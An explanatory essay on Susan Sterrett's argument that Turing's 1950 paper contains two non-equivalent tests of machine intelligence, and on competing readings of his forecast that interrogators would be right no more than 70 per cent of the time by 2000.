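# Susan Sterrett on Turing's two tests and what his forecast for 2000 meant

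## What did Turing describe in 1950, and what did he forecast?

The Turing test is a proposed test of machine intelligence. In its familiar form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a human and a machine, and has to say which is which. The British mathematician Alan Turing set out the idea in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), a paper for the philosophy journal *Mind*. He also forecast that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers play his "imitation game" so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

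People still disagree about what Turing was predicting. He described more than one game in the paper and did not say which one his forecast was about. Readers also disagree about what the 70 per cent was for. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, several accounts treat the forecast as the scoring rule for the test, while others measure the machine against chance or against the results of a game between humans. In *Turing's two tests for intelligence* (2000), the philosopher Susan Sterrett showed that Turing's paper contains two different tests, which he presented as equivalent but can give different results. She makes no claim about which of them Turing meant, and she repeated this twenty years later in *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test* because other writers kept attributing such a claim to her.

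### A man, a woman and an interrogator

Turing opened, on page 433, with the question "Can machines think?" but almost at once replaced it with another, which he could state in terms of a game. Answering the original question by studying how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think" would amount to taking a Gallup poll, which he found absurd. Bernardo Gonçalves (2024) points out in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* that parlour games of this sort already existed.

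In the game Turing describes, A is a man, B is a woman, and C, the interrogator, may be of either sex. C sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and questions them to work out which is the man and which is the woman. At the end C must declare either that X is A and Y is B, or the reverse. A and B type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, so that C can't identify them by voice.

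The object of the man, A, is "to try and cause C to make the wrong identification" (page 434), and he may lie to do it. Asked about the length of his hair, he might reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The object of the woman, B, is to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can protest that she is the woman and that C should ignore the other player, but the man can type the same thing, which limits the advantage of telling the truth.

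Sterrett calls this the Original Imitation Game. The interrogator must choose one of two verdicts, so every round ends in a right or wrong identification. The fooling rate is the share of wrong identifications over many rounds. Turing does not estimate that rate for men, and it would presumably vary a good deal with the man's talent for the part and the interrogator's skill.

### A machine takes the man's part

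On page 434 Turing asks what will happen when a machine takes the part of A, and whether the interrogator will then "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. He states that these questions replace the original one about thinking. To answer them, an experimenter would run many rounds with men as A and many with the machine as A, then compare how often the interrogator was wrong in each set. Turing names no percentage here. He does not mention B again, so a literal reader will suppose that the woman still plays that part. He also does not say whether the interrogator still believes that one of the hidden players is a man.

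The next two pages contain little about men and women. In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move. On page 435 he assumes that the machine's best strategy is to give "answers that would naturally be given by a man". On page 436 he limits the machines to digital computers and considers the suggestion that someone should run the experiment, with a number of interrogators and "statistics compiled to show how often the right identification was given". He replies that he is asking whether there are imaginable computers that would do well, not whether the computers of 1950 would.

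Turing then spends several pages explaining what a digital computer is and describes a property he calls universality. Given enough storage and speed, and the right program, a single digital computer can mimic any machine that moves between separate, definite states. He illustrates this on page 441 with another round of the game, in which the computer plays A and the machine it has to mimic plays B.

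Because digital computers are universal, Turing can restate his question on page 442. He asks whether one particular computer, which he calls C (the letter he had earlier given to the interrogator), could play the part of A satisfactorily if it had adequate storage, more speed and an appropriate program, "the part of B being taken by a man". This version no longer mentions the woman, and it drops the comparison with a human A by replacing "as often" with "satisfactorily". Turing may have used "man" to mean a human being of either sex, a suggestion that Sterrett credits to Colin Allen and finds very plausible.

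### The forecast, clause by clause

The forecast follows a few lines later, on page 442. Turing presents it as his own belief, to help the reader follow his replies to objections in the next part of the paper, and he defends publishing conjectures as long as the author marks them as such. He admits on page 454 that he has no "very convincing arguments of a positive nature". He adds on page 455 that the only satisfactory support would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described".

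Turing wrote "in about fifty years' time", which points to around 2000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* cautions against reading much into "about", because Turing immediately goes on to speak of the end of the century. He predicted that it "will be possible to programme" such computers, which is a claim about what programmers could do by then, whether or not anyone had done it. A poor showing in a contest in 2000 would therefore be evidence against his forecast, but not conclusive evidence.

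Turing forecast computers with "a storage capacity of about 10⁹". He gave no unit in that sentence, but on the previous page he had defined storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, so the unit is the bit. A billion bits is about 125 megabytes. The computer then running at Manchester had a capacity of about 165,000 bits by his reckoning, so he was forecasting roughly 6,000 times as much.

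Turing explained the 10⁹ figure on page 455. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He inclined to the low end and thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of it. He wrote that he would be surprised if satisfactory play of the imitation game needed more than 10⁹, "at any rate against a blind man", which was half his figure for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Turing thought writing the program was the harder problem. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day himself, and supposed that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. That comes to about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50), very close to the storage figure. He did not state the connection, but the fifty years and the 10⁹ look like parts of one calculation. He hoped for a quicker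 method and went on to propose machines that learn.

Turing does not define an "average interrogator". The plain sense is an ordinary person, and Gonçalves notes a 1952 radio discussion that supports this reading, in which Turing wanted judges who "should not be expert about machines". Alexandre Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that the phrase refers primarily to a mathematical abstraction, the mean of many judges' verdicts. An ordinary person's success rate can differ from that mean. If half the interrogators catch the machine nine times in ten and the other half do no better than guess, the mean is exactly 70 per cent right, although no single interrogator performs at that level. On either reading, an experimenter needs many rounds, because a "chance" of 70 per cent cannot be measured in one.

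Turing mentions five minutes of questioning only in his forecast. His rules on pages 433 and 434 set no time limit, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that he never stipulated a duration for the game. He does not say whether the interrogator has five minutes with each player or five minutes to divide between them. Either way, the time is short. In Turing's specimen dialogue, the witness takes about 30 seconds to answer an addition problem and 15 to give a chess move, so those two answers would use up 45 of the 300 seconds.

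**The 70 per cent.** The interrogator is to have no "more than 70 per cent. chance" of being right. Because every round ends in one of two verdicts, the right and wrong shares add up to 100 per cent:

fooling rate = 100 per cent − share of right identifications

If interrogators are right at most 70 per cent of the time, the fooling rate is at least 30 per cent. An interrogator who tossed a coin, or who could find no difference between the players, would be right half the time on average, so the fooling rate would be 50 per cent. A machine that only just met the forecast would lose seven rounds in ten, and the interrogator would do 20 percentage points better than chance. A fooling rate above 50 per cent would mean that interrogators picked the wrong player more often than the right one.

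Turing also forecast that by the end of the century people would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

In the forecast sentence, the machine has to play "the imitation game" and the interrogator, C, has to make "the right identification". Turing does not say there who the other player is, or whether C is looking for the woman, the human or the machine. By this point he had already used the game with several casts. Gonçalves counts four, which the table below lists alongside the forecast and a later example.

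| Page in *Mind* | Player A | Player B | What the interrogator must identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 433 | A man | A woman | The man and the woman |
| 434 | A machine | Not restated (a woman, if nothing else changes) | Not restated |
| 441 | A digital computer | The machine that it mimics | The computer and the other machine |
| 442, before the forecast | A digital computer | A man | Not restated |
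| 442, the forecast | A computer | Not stated | "The right identification" |
| 453 | A digital computer and a man, with no letters given | | The computer and the man |

The example on page 453 comes from a passage on telepathy, which Turing took seriously. A man with telepathic gifts correctly names the suit of 130 cards out of 400, the computer gets about 104 right by guessing, and so the interrogator "makes the right identification". Here the phrase clearly means telling a human from a machine. On page 434, a man tried to cause the wrong identification by passing for a woman.

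Many readers apply the later sense to the forecast without saying so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, describes a game between a person and a machine, then quotes the forecast as a statement about that game. S. Traiger's *Making the right identification in the Turing test* (2000), by contrast, rejects the usual account that Turing's test is whether a computer can pass for a human, and bases the test on the game that opens Turing's paper.

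## Why does Sterrett say the paper contains two different tests?

Sterrett reads two passages of Turing's paper literally and asks what an experimenter would have to do to carry out the test each describes. The test on page 434 requires comparing two sets of games, while the one on page 442, as usually read, has only one set and nothing to compare it with. Because the procedures differ, she denies that the tests are equivalent, and she argues that the neglected test on page 434 is the better test of intelligence.

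### Two sets of games, or one

Sterrett calls the comparison on page 434 the Original Imitation Game Test, or OIG Test. On her reading, a woman plays B throughout, and the interrogator always tries to pick out the woman. A man and a machine compete against the woman in separate rounds, each trying to be taken for her. To pass, the machine has to fool the interrogator as often as the men do.

On page 442 a computer plays A and a man plays B. Sterrett concedes that Turing "is not explicit" there about what the interrogator has to determine. She adopts the standard reading, in which the interrogator must say which player is the computer and which is the man, and calls this the Standard Turing Test, or STT. The test measures how difficult the "average" interrogator finds this, and she notes that Turing elsewhere indicates a limit of five minutes. The word "average" and the five minutes both come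 from Turing's forecast sentence, so her definition includes two of the forecast's conditions, but it leaves out the 70 per cent, which she does not discuss in her 2020 paper.

In the STT, the man answers as he normally would while the machine has to pass for human, and Sterrett concludes that this gives the man an advantage. The interrogator also compares the two players directly and judges which one is human, a judgement nobody makes in the OIG Test. She describes the STT as a "masculinized" version of the original game, in which the machine impersonates a man instead of a woman. If Turing used "man" to mean a human being of either sex, the label fits less well, but the procedure stays the same.

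The machine has to deceive the interrogator in both tests, but in the OIG Test the human it is compared with has to do so too. *Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (2026), which takes up Sterrett's distinction, draws the contrast a little too sharply. It describes the original version as a game of deception and the standard one as more a matter of authenticity, meaning whether the interrogator can accept the computer as a thinking agent.

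### How the same machine can pass one and fail the other

Suppose a machine playing the woman's rival fools interrogators in 35 per cent of its rounds. In the OIG Test, that would be a good result if men managed 20 per cent and a poor one if they managed 45. The STT has no such baseline, because no human in it attempts the machine's task. An experimenter would have to judge the 35 per cent against another standard, such as chance or a fixed percentage.

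Sterrett's own example uses much lower numbers. The man might fool the interrogator only 1 per cent of the time and the computer 3 per cent. Both do badly, but the computer does better than the man at the same task. Sterrett counts this possibility as a virtue of the OIG Test, because a test of machine intelligence should not rule out in advance that the machine is the better player.

An experimenter would need many rounds to establish a result like hers. In 100 rounds each, rates of 3 per cent and 1 per cent differ by only two rounds, which could easily be luck. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the experimenter would need about 770 rounds with men and 770 with the machine.

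Sterrett's point holds only if "doing better" means doing the same task better, because a machine can also win the STT. If interrogators take it for the human in 60 per cent of rounds, it has beaten the real human more often than not. But the human was not trying to impersonate anyone, so this result would show that the machine matched the interrogators' idea of a human more closely than this human did, not which of the two would be better at passing for somebody else.

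Her other reason for separating the tests is that the OIG Test does not use similarity to a human as its criterion. The philosopher Paul Churchland had assumed that any test of machine intelligence must be a test of behavioural similarity, and Sterrett offers the OIG Test as a counterexample. The man's performance sets the level the machine must reach, but the machine's answers need not resemble his, and it could win more often with quite different tactics. For the same reason, Sterrett holds that the test is not restricted to any particular species and that it escapes many of the philosophical criticisms that have led people to dismiss the Turing test. This defence works against objections to similarity as a standard, but less well against doubts that success in any conversation, however it is scored, is good evidence of thinking.

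### How far the interrogator's skill drops out

Sterrett regards the STT's dependence on the interrogator as its main weakness, since a discerning interrogator will catch a machine that a careless one would miss. In the OIG Test, she argues, a discerning interrogator makes the task harder for both the man and the machine, and an easily fooled one makes it easier for both. The result compares the two, so the interrogator's skill is "screened off".

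The table uses invented numbers to illustrate when this works. It shows how often one machine, and the men it is compared with, fool each of three kinds of interrogator.

| Interrogators (invented) | Men as A, OIG Test | Machine as A, OIG Test | Machine's rate ÷ men's rate | Machine in the STT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30% | 36% | 1.2 | 40% |
| Harsher with everyone | 15% | 18% | 1.2 | 20% |
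| Ordinary with men, expert at spotting machines | 30% | 9% | 0.3 | 10% |

With the harsher interrogators, both rates in the OIG Test fall by half and the machine stays ahead. In the STT its rate also halves, so under a fixed mark of, say, 30 per cent the same machine would pass with the ordinary interrogators and fail with the harsher ones. This is the case Sterrett has in mind, and here she is right. (The lead does shrink from six percentage points to three, so the experimenter would need more rounds to be sure of it.)

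Interrogators who are good only at spotting machines lower the machine's success rate but not the men's. The machine now loses the OIG Test to men it was beating before, although neither it nor they have changed. This could happen even if the interrogators believed that every round was between a man and a woman, because someone who gets an answer from X that no person would type will pick Y as the woman. A machine can therefore lose by seeming male or by seeming not to be human, while a man in practice risks only seeming male. Interrogators who knew that a machine might be playing could look for such answers, but Turing does not say what the interrogators are supposed to know.

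Sterrett could answer that a machine with obvious giveaways deserves to lose, because the test is meant to measure whether a player can notice and avoid its own giveaways. That seems fair, but the machine still loses the round because of a giveaway only if the interrogator recognises it. In one place she writes that the OIG Test "tends to screen off" sensitivity to the interrogator's skill, and the arithmetic supports only this cautious wording.

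The comparison is also uninformative if the interrogators are very bad or very good. Interrogators who guess by tossing a coin will be wrong half the time whoever plays A, so even a hopeless program would match the human baseline. Infallible interrogators would never be fooled, so the program and the human would tie at zero. The OIG Test still needs interrogators who catch some players but not all.

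### Why she wants the human to pretend

Separate rounds make the comparison fairer, but Sterrett needs another reason for making the task impersonation. She begins with ordinary conversation, much of which follows habit and convention. People can reply suitably without much thought, and she calls such replies "machine-like". An interrogator who only chats with a human and a machine may therefore be comparing one set of habits with another.

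In 2000, Sterrett illustrated the problem with knot-tying and diving. A contestant who has practised a knot until he can tie it without thinking hasn't cheated in a knot-tying test. But an intelligence test loses its point, she observes, if someone has coached the candidate to recite the answers. So a test of intellectual skill needs a task that can't be done by habit alone.

Sterrett says a man who has to pass for a woman must do two things. He has to recognise and suppress an answer that would give him away, and then make up a suitable one. When the interrogator asks about hair, a man with a short back and sides has to hold back the truth and think of a style that a woman might wear. Turing's sample answer, that the hair is shingled, requires knowing the name of a women's haircut.

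The same reasoning applies less directly to a machine. The man presumably has masculine habits of speech, so if he does well he has probably overridden some of them. But a programmer might build a machine to play a woman from the start. It would then have no masculine habits to suppress, and its success might reflect the programmer's foresight rather than any scrutiny of its own answers. It would still have to avoid answers that reveal it as a machine, but the fooling rate alone can't show how it did so.

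Sterrett denies that gender is essential. She wrote in 2000 that "some other aspect of human life might well serve", but defended Turing's use of gender because it is so ingrained in how people talk. She says others try to draw gendered responses from us before we know our own names. In 2020 she added that she would now speak of what the task requires of cis-gendered participants. This qualification also matters for the measurement, because the human baseline depends on which people play A and how far the part is from their usual way of speaking.

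Sterrett thinks gender is a particularly good choice of task, but she claims the test would keep its virtues without it. Shah and Warwick (2016), in *Imitating Gender as a Measure for Artificial Intelligence*, list her among those who regard gender as an important feature of Turing's game. That description has some basis, but it leaves out the second point.

### The sponge diver

Sterrett uses American television shows to illustrate what the OIG Test would look like without gender. In *What's My Line?*, which began in February 1950, a panel tried to discover a contestant's occupation by asking questions. The contestant had to answer truthfully with "yes" or "no", so nearly all the ingenuity had to come from the panel. In *To Tell the Truth*, a later show, the panel questioned three contestants who all claimed to be the same person. The real one had to tell the truth, while the two impostors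 made up answers. Each panellist voted separately on who was genuine.

In an episode from January 1964, the panellists had to identify Don Hutchison, a professional sponge diver from Florida. One panellist asked an impostor what his most dangerous enemy was when diving, and he tried to dodge the question by saying carelessness. When she pressed him for a living creature, he offered sharks and barracuda, then said nothing was really dangerous. Sterrett found this laughably desperate, but three of the four panellists voted for him.

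The impostor had to judge what would satisfy four panellists who knew no more about sponge diving than he did, and he could do that without knowing what Hutchison would have said. Sterrett uses the episode to distinguish imitation from impersonation, and thinks "impersonation game" would have been a better name for Turing's game. The show would become the Original Imitation Game if it had one fewer impostor and three fewer panellists, everyone typed, and the person to impersonate was "a woman". She has proposed *To Tell the Truth*, with machines playing against humans, as a new grand challenge for computers.

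The change of subject creates a problem, which Sterrett's account of an earlier contest illustrates. In 2011 IBM's Watson program beat the two leading human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson had processed all of Wikipedia, and its designers had noticed that more than 95 per cent of the correct responses were titles of Wikipedia articles. Sterrett warns against mistaking such a victory for a more general ability, and points to Watson's much poorer results in medical diagnosis. A machine with a large store of text about sponge diving might likewise beat a human impostor by recalling facts, without the resourcefulness she wants to measure. An experimenter would have to choose a part for which neither player had a ready stock of answers. Passing for a woman raises the same problem if the machine has plenty of women's writing to draw on.

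Sterrett also considers a test without impersonation. In Nicola Damassino's Questioning Turing Test, the machine asks questions to work out which famous person someone is thinking of, and humans do the same in other rounds. Damassino scores how often the questioner is right, how few questions it needs and how human its questions seem. Sterrett would drop the last measure, and the machine could then beat the human at the same task without resembling one. Her willingness to accept this version shows that the comparison is fair because of the separate rounds. Impersonation is there to make the players examine their own responses.

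In 2020 Sterrett connected that purpose with bias in the AI systems that banks, health insurers and courts use. A system that could recognise and override an inappropriate learned response would be valuable there, and she calls such AI "wise" rather than merely "clever". The connection is suggestive, but the game rewards a player for overriding answers that would lose it the round. A machine could become very good at that without getting better at recognising an answer that is unfair to a loan applicant.

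### Moor's defence of the standard reading

The philosopher James Moor took up her argument in 2001. In *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001) he defends the standard interpretation of the imitation game against what he calls "the rival gender interpretation", while noting that Turing himself proposed several variations. He treats the test as an inductive one and rejects the common suggestion that it is an operational definition. On an operational definition, passing the test would simply be what "thinking" means. On an inductive view, passing is evidence that a machine thinks, and further evidence could strengthen or overturn the conclusion. (Moor also pronounced on Turing's forecast, using the results of a contest held in 2000.)

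In *Nested algorithms and "the original imitation game test"*, Sterrett (2002) was pleased that Moor had recognised her claim as a normative one about which test is better, rather than a claim about Turing's intentions. But she thought his description could mislead readers, so she clarified that she was contrasting the test in the opening section of Turing's paper with the one in section 5, where page 442 falls. She added that the difference in their overall structure was philosophically significant.

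Sterrett has the stronger argument in this exchange about whether the two tests are equivalent. She is defending a test structure that includes a human baseline, which the term "gender interpretation" obscures by suggesting that the dispute is about whether the machine should pretend to be a woman or a human. An experimenter could have the machine impersonate a woman in the STT and count how often it succeeded, and the test would still lack that baseline. Even if Moor is right that the standard reading is the best interpretation of Turing, it doesn't follow that the test on page 434 gives the same results as the STT.

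Moor's inductive view weakens Sterrett's case that the OIG Test is superior. If a pass is only evidence, experimenters can respond to a result that depended too much on gullible interrogators by repeating the STT with sharper ones, rather than abandoning the test. They would still lack a human score on the same task, so they could learn how robust the machine's performance was, but not whether a person would have done better.

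Other readers have been less careful than Moor. Sterrett complained in 2020 that Wikipedia's entry on the Turing test accused her of conflating the two tests, when her 2000 paper set out to distinguish them. She thinks Turing didn't notice that he had described two different tests. If so, there may be no clear answer to which one he had in mind, but her argument that they differ doesn't depend on his intention.

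## Which game was the forecast about, and was 70 per cent a pass mark?

Turing forecast how often an average interrogator would make "the right identification", so checking the forecast requires deciding what the interrogator has to identify. An experimenter can score a verdict as right or wrong whoever the players are, but the interrogator's questions depend on what he or she believes A and B to be, and a machine might withstand one line of questioning but not another.

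### The woman or the machine

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford call the two main readings the "gender test" and the "species test", terms they take from Judith Genova. In the species test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human. In the gender test, a machine and a woman each claim to be the woman, and the interrogator has to decide which one is. The interrogator does not suspect that a machine is playing. Hayes and Ford note that Turing mentions no change to the rules when the machine takes the man's part, so they see no need to assume he made one.

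The two tests require different skills. Hayes and Ford cite Robin Lakoff's finding that American women tend to use more colour words than men, and distinguish crimson from scarlet where a man would usually say red. An interrogator in the gender test might ask about colours, and the machine would need to recognise why it was being asked. A trick from the Loebner competition, a contest for conversational programs, would be more useful in the species test. The winning program sometimes mistyped a word, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. In the gender test, the interrogator already takes both players for people and so would learn little from a typing error.

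Another reading falls between these two, in which the interrogator looks for the woman but knows that the other player could be a machine. If the interrogator knows that it is one, finding the woman and finding the machine become the same task, and the machine gains nothing by sounding female unless it also sounds human.

Diane Proudfoot's *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* groups Sterrett with Saul Traiger as literal readers. Traiger's *Making the right identification in the Turing test* takes its title from Turing's own phrase. On a literal reading, making the right identification would mean picking out the real woman. Turing's wording gives this reading some support, because he first writes of a "wrong identification" in the man-woman game and uses the same vocabulary in the forecast without redefining it.

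Warwick and Shah, in *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*, read the phrase the other way. For them, the interrogator makes the right identification by correctly saying whether the hidden players are human or computer.

### Copeland's evidence for the standard reading

The sentences just before the forecast support Warwick and Shah. Turing opens section 6 of his paper by announcing a debate on "Can machines think?" and on "the variant of it quoted at the end of the last section", in which a man plays B. He then writes "Consider first the more accurate form of the question", and the forecast is the next sentence. So he was apparently answering the version with a man as B. Neither player in that game is a woman, so an interrogator asked to find the woman could not succeed.

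Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited Turing's writings in *The Essential Turing* (2004), also bases his argument on player B. He argues that having a man play B "runs contrary" to the idea that the machine has to imitate a woman. The argument is weaker if "man" on page 442 means any human being, because B could then be a woman in some rounds. But Turing is unlikely to have chosen that word if he needed B to be a woman in every round.

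Copeland adds two radio broadcasts that Turing made after the paper appeared. In the first, a BBC talk in May 1951 called *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said that by the end of the century programmers would probably be able to make a machine answer questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether the answers came from a man or the machine. He imagined something like a viva voce examination, with typed questions and answers.

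The second was a discussion in January 1952, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Turing proposed a test in which a machine "has to try and pretend to be a man" and must deceive "a considerable proportion" of a jury. The jurors would judge many times and would sometimes question a real man, so that they couldn't simply answer "machine" every time. Turing said a juror could accuse the witness of only pretending to be a man. Here "man" must mean a human being, since the jurors are trying to detect a machine.

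Neither broadcast describes exactly the game in the forecast. The 1952 jurors question one witness at a time, and the 1951 version seems to work the same way, because in 1950 Turing had described a viva voce as the game "with the player B omitted". A later broadcast also can't prove what he meant in 1950. But the 1951 sentence gives the same date as the forecast, makes the same kind of claim about what programmers will be able to do, and leaves no doubt about what the questioner has to guess. Copeland concludes only that Turing was "rather unlikely" to have intended a test in which the computer must impersonate a woman. The evidence supports that conclusion, and supports the standard reading of the forecast at least as well.

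Turing presented his successive questions as equivalent. If he believed that, he would have had little reason to say which game he was forecasting, and he may have expected the forecast to hold in all of them. But if Sterrett is right that the tests are not equivalent, success in one game does not confirm the forecast for another. This last point is an inference from her distinction, and she does not argue it herself.

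### A third design

Copeland thinks the man-woman game is still relevant on the standard reading. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, had called that game a "red herring", but Copeland replies in his introduction to Turing's paper that it is part of how the test is scored. An experimenter would first find out how often men fool interrogators when they pretend to be women, then see whether interrogators are wrong as often when a computer pretends to be human.

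Proudfoot accepts this rule and uses it to explain "satisfactorily" on page 442. On her reading, the machine plays satisfactorily if it fools interrogators at least as often as the men do. This fits her wider view that, for Turing, whether something is intelligent depends partly on how people respond to it. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), which proposes the test as a basis for evaluating artificial general intelligence, also follows Copeland's scoring.

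This adds a third design to Sterrett's two, combining the game of the STT with the comparison of the OIG Test. Copeland can therefore use both passages, the "as often" question on page 434 and the man who plays B on page 442. The drawback is that the man and the machine no longer have the same task, since the man has to pass for a woman and the machine for a human being.

This matters for Sterrett's argument that a comparison cancels out the interrogator's skill. Suppose one group of interrogators is good at catching men who pose as women but knows little about machines. The men might fool them 10 per cent of the time and the machine 25 per cent, so the machine passes. A second group has the opposite strengths, and the rates are 30 per cent for the men and 15 for the machine, so the same machine fails. In the OIG Test, an eye for unconvincing women would count against both contestants. In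 Copeland's design it counts only against the men. General shrewdness might still lower both rates, but Sterrett's main reason for preferring the OIG Test carries over only in part. (This too is an inference from her argument.)

Copeland's version also assumes that "as often" still applies on a later page, where Turing no longer uses the phrase. That is reasonable if Turing meant "satisfactorily" as shorthand for the earlier standard, and his claim that his questions were equivalent suggests he did. Copeland's version is still a reconstruction, because Turing never states the rule in this combined form.

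### Did Turing mean any one game?

Gonçalves thinks it is a mistake to search for the correct version of the imitation game. He reads the game as a thought experiment and compares Turing's changes of players with a method described by the physicist Ernst Mach, who held that thought experiments work by varying the conditions, continuously if possible. In Mach's example, someone imagines a falling stone farther and farther from the earth. There is no distance at which the stone should suddenly lose its tendency to fall, and eventually the moon looks like another falling stone.

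Gonçalves argues that Turing likewise varied the players to ask one general question. Could A imitate the intellectual stereotypes associated with B's type well enough to deceive C, despite their physical differences? The answer is already known for two of the line-ups. A man can sometimes pass for a woman, as people who played parlour games knew, and a digital computer can imitate another discrete-state machine because it is universal. The answer is still open for the line-ups that put a machine against a woman or a man. For Gonçalves, the question of whether the machine's goal changes between pages 434 and 442 "vanishes".

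Gonçalves also offers a historical explanation for the woman in the game. In a lecture of June 1949, Jefferson had argued that sex hormones cause behaviour that automata could not reproduce, and imagined a real tortoise finding a mechanical one "a disappointing mate". Gonçalves suggests that Turing's gendered game was an ironic reply. This would explain why gender is prominent in the 1950 paper and absent from the broadcasts, and it does not require the machine to pass for a woman in every later version of the game.

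Gonçalves also doubts that the 30 per cent was chiefly a measurement. He connects it with Turing's other forecast, about how people would come to speak of machines thinking, and takes it to express in round numbers what it would be like to live in a culture where people spoke that way. He reads Turing's suggestion to run the experiment at the end of the century as part of the same effort to persuade, since Turing had just called his own arguments "recitations tending to produce belief".

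This explains the looseness of the text well, but it explains the forecast less well. Turing gave the forecast a date, a storage capacity, a time limit and a percentage, more than a thought experiment needs. Gonçalves himself calls it the least underspecified version and the one Turing links most directly to a future experiment. Even if Turing had no favourite game, anyone checking whether he was right still has to pick one and say which, because the fooling rate may differ between games.

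Gonçalves adds the condition that nobody may specially prepare the machine for the game, which would rule out every practical test so far. He cites Turing's remark that arranging a machine's experiences to produce an intended structure would be "a gross form of cheating". But Turing evidently allowed some preparation. His forecast is about programming computers "to make them play the imitation game", and later in the paper he writes of "preparing our machine for its part" by teaching it.

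### A forecast and a pass mark

Readers have often turned Turing's percentage into a rule for passing. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman fooled 33 per cent of its interrogators, and SelfAwarePatterns' *What does the Turing test really mean* (2014) explained that 30 per cent counted as a pass, while calling Turing's figure something of an offhand remark. Hayes and Ford had misread Turing more seriously in 1995, saying that he suggested ten-minute conversations and wanted a machine that could successfully take the man's place 70 per cent of the time. Turing wrote five minutes, and the 70 per cent was the interrogator's success rate. A machine that only just met his forecast would succeed 30 per cent of the time, 40 percentage points below their target. Copeland lists other writers who also mistook the interrogator's success rate for the machine's.

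*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) takes the criterion to be whether the interrogator decides wrongly as often as in the man-woman game, and treats the five minutes and the 70 per cent as a separate prediction about machines around 2000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes the empirical question of whether computers have reached that level from the conceptual question of whether reaching it would show that they think.

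Turing's text supports separating the forecast from a pass mark. The forecast has a date because it is a guess about the progress of programming, but a pass mark needs none, since a machine that deserved to pass in 2000 would have deserved to pass in 1960. The best argument on the other side is that 70 per cent is the only success rate Turing attaches to playing the game well, and that he gives it straight after replacing "as often" with the vague "satisfactorily". It is also the only figure available to define "satisfactorily" or the "considerable proportion" of the 1952 jury. But Turing never says that this level of success would be enough to pass.

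*The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) likewise finds no concrete success rule in Turing and considers 30 per cent too low. It would require 50 per cent, the chance level, in the three-player game. Hayes and Ford object to marks of that kind because when interrogators cannot tell the players apart, they have merely failed to detect a difference, and somebody can always reply that they should have asked better questions. Their conclusion that the imitation game can test only for complete success is too strong, because a machine can fool interrogators more or less often.

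The forecast sets a fixed threshold, while the one set by "as often" depends on how well men do. The table compares the two using invented rates, all from games in which the player tries to pass for the woman.

| Men's fooling rate | Machine's fooling rate | Forecast (at least 30%) | Does the machine fool interrogators as often as the men? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | Met | Yes, more often |
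| 30% | 30% | Met | Yes, equally often |
| 50% | 30% | Met | No |
| 20% | 25% | Missed | Yes, more often |

If *m* is the machine's fooling rate and *h* is the men's, the forecast requires *m* ≥ 30 per cent and the OIG Test requires *m* ≥ *h*. The two criteria give different results whenever *m* falls between 30 per cent and *h*. In the third row, the forecast comes true but the machine fails the test. In the fourth, the machine passes, but the forecast is wrong about how well it would play. Sterrett does not herself claim that the forecast and the OIG Test can give different results; this is an inference from the distinction she drew.

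The arithmetic is this simple only if the forecast was about the man-woman game. On the standard reading, an experimenter would need one machine rate for the forecast, from games in which the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human, and another for the OIG Test. Under Copeland's rule, the same machine rate could be used for both the forecast and the pass mark, but the men's rate would come from a different game.

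There is some evidence that *h* is low. *Testing the Turing Test* (2004) reports an experiment in which men consistently failed at Turing's game. If men usually fool interrogators in fewer than three rounds out of ten, a machine could reach the relative mark before it fulfilled Turing's forecast.

### "At least 100 years"

In the 1952 discussion, Newman supposed that a match between a man and a machine would be a long time off "if the machine is to stand any chance with no questions barred". Turing answered, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say." That puts the match in 2052 at the earliest, about half a century later than the date in his 1950 forecast.

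Copeland resolves the difference by taking the 1952 remark to concern "success of a more substantial nature". Using his scoring rule, he restates it as a prediction that it will be at least 2052 before a computer pretending to be human fools jurors as often as a man pretending to be a woman does, with no questions barred. If that is right, Turing expected machines to reach the 30 per cent level about fifty years before they could pass the test, so he can't have regarded 30 per cent as the pass mark.

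The restatement attributes a good deal to Turing that he didn't say. Newman asked when a machine would "stand any chance", which sounds like less than matching a human score, and nobody in the broadcast mentions a game between a man and a woman. The freedom to ask about anything was also not new in 1952, since Turing had written in 1950 that questions and answers could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour".

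Other differences do make the 1952 test harder to pass. Turing mentioned no five-minute limit, and a longer conversation gives a machine more chances to slip. The jurors also questioned one witness at a time, a format that Copeland thinks is biased against machines because jurors are determined not to be fooled. In ten such interviews from a test of Parry, an early conversational program, jurors misidentified the witness five times, four of them by taking a human for a computer. Newman, who had started the Manchester computer project, also proposed to write some of the questions himself, although Turing had just said that the jurors should not be experts on machines.

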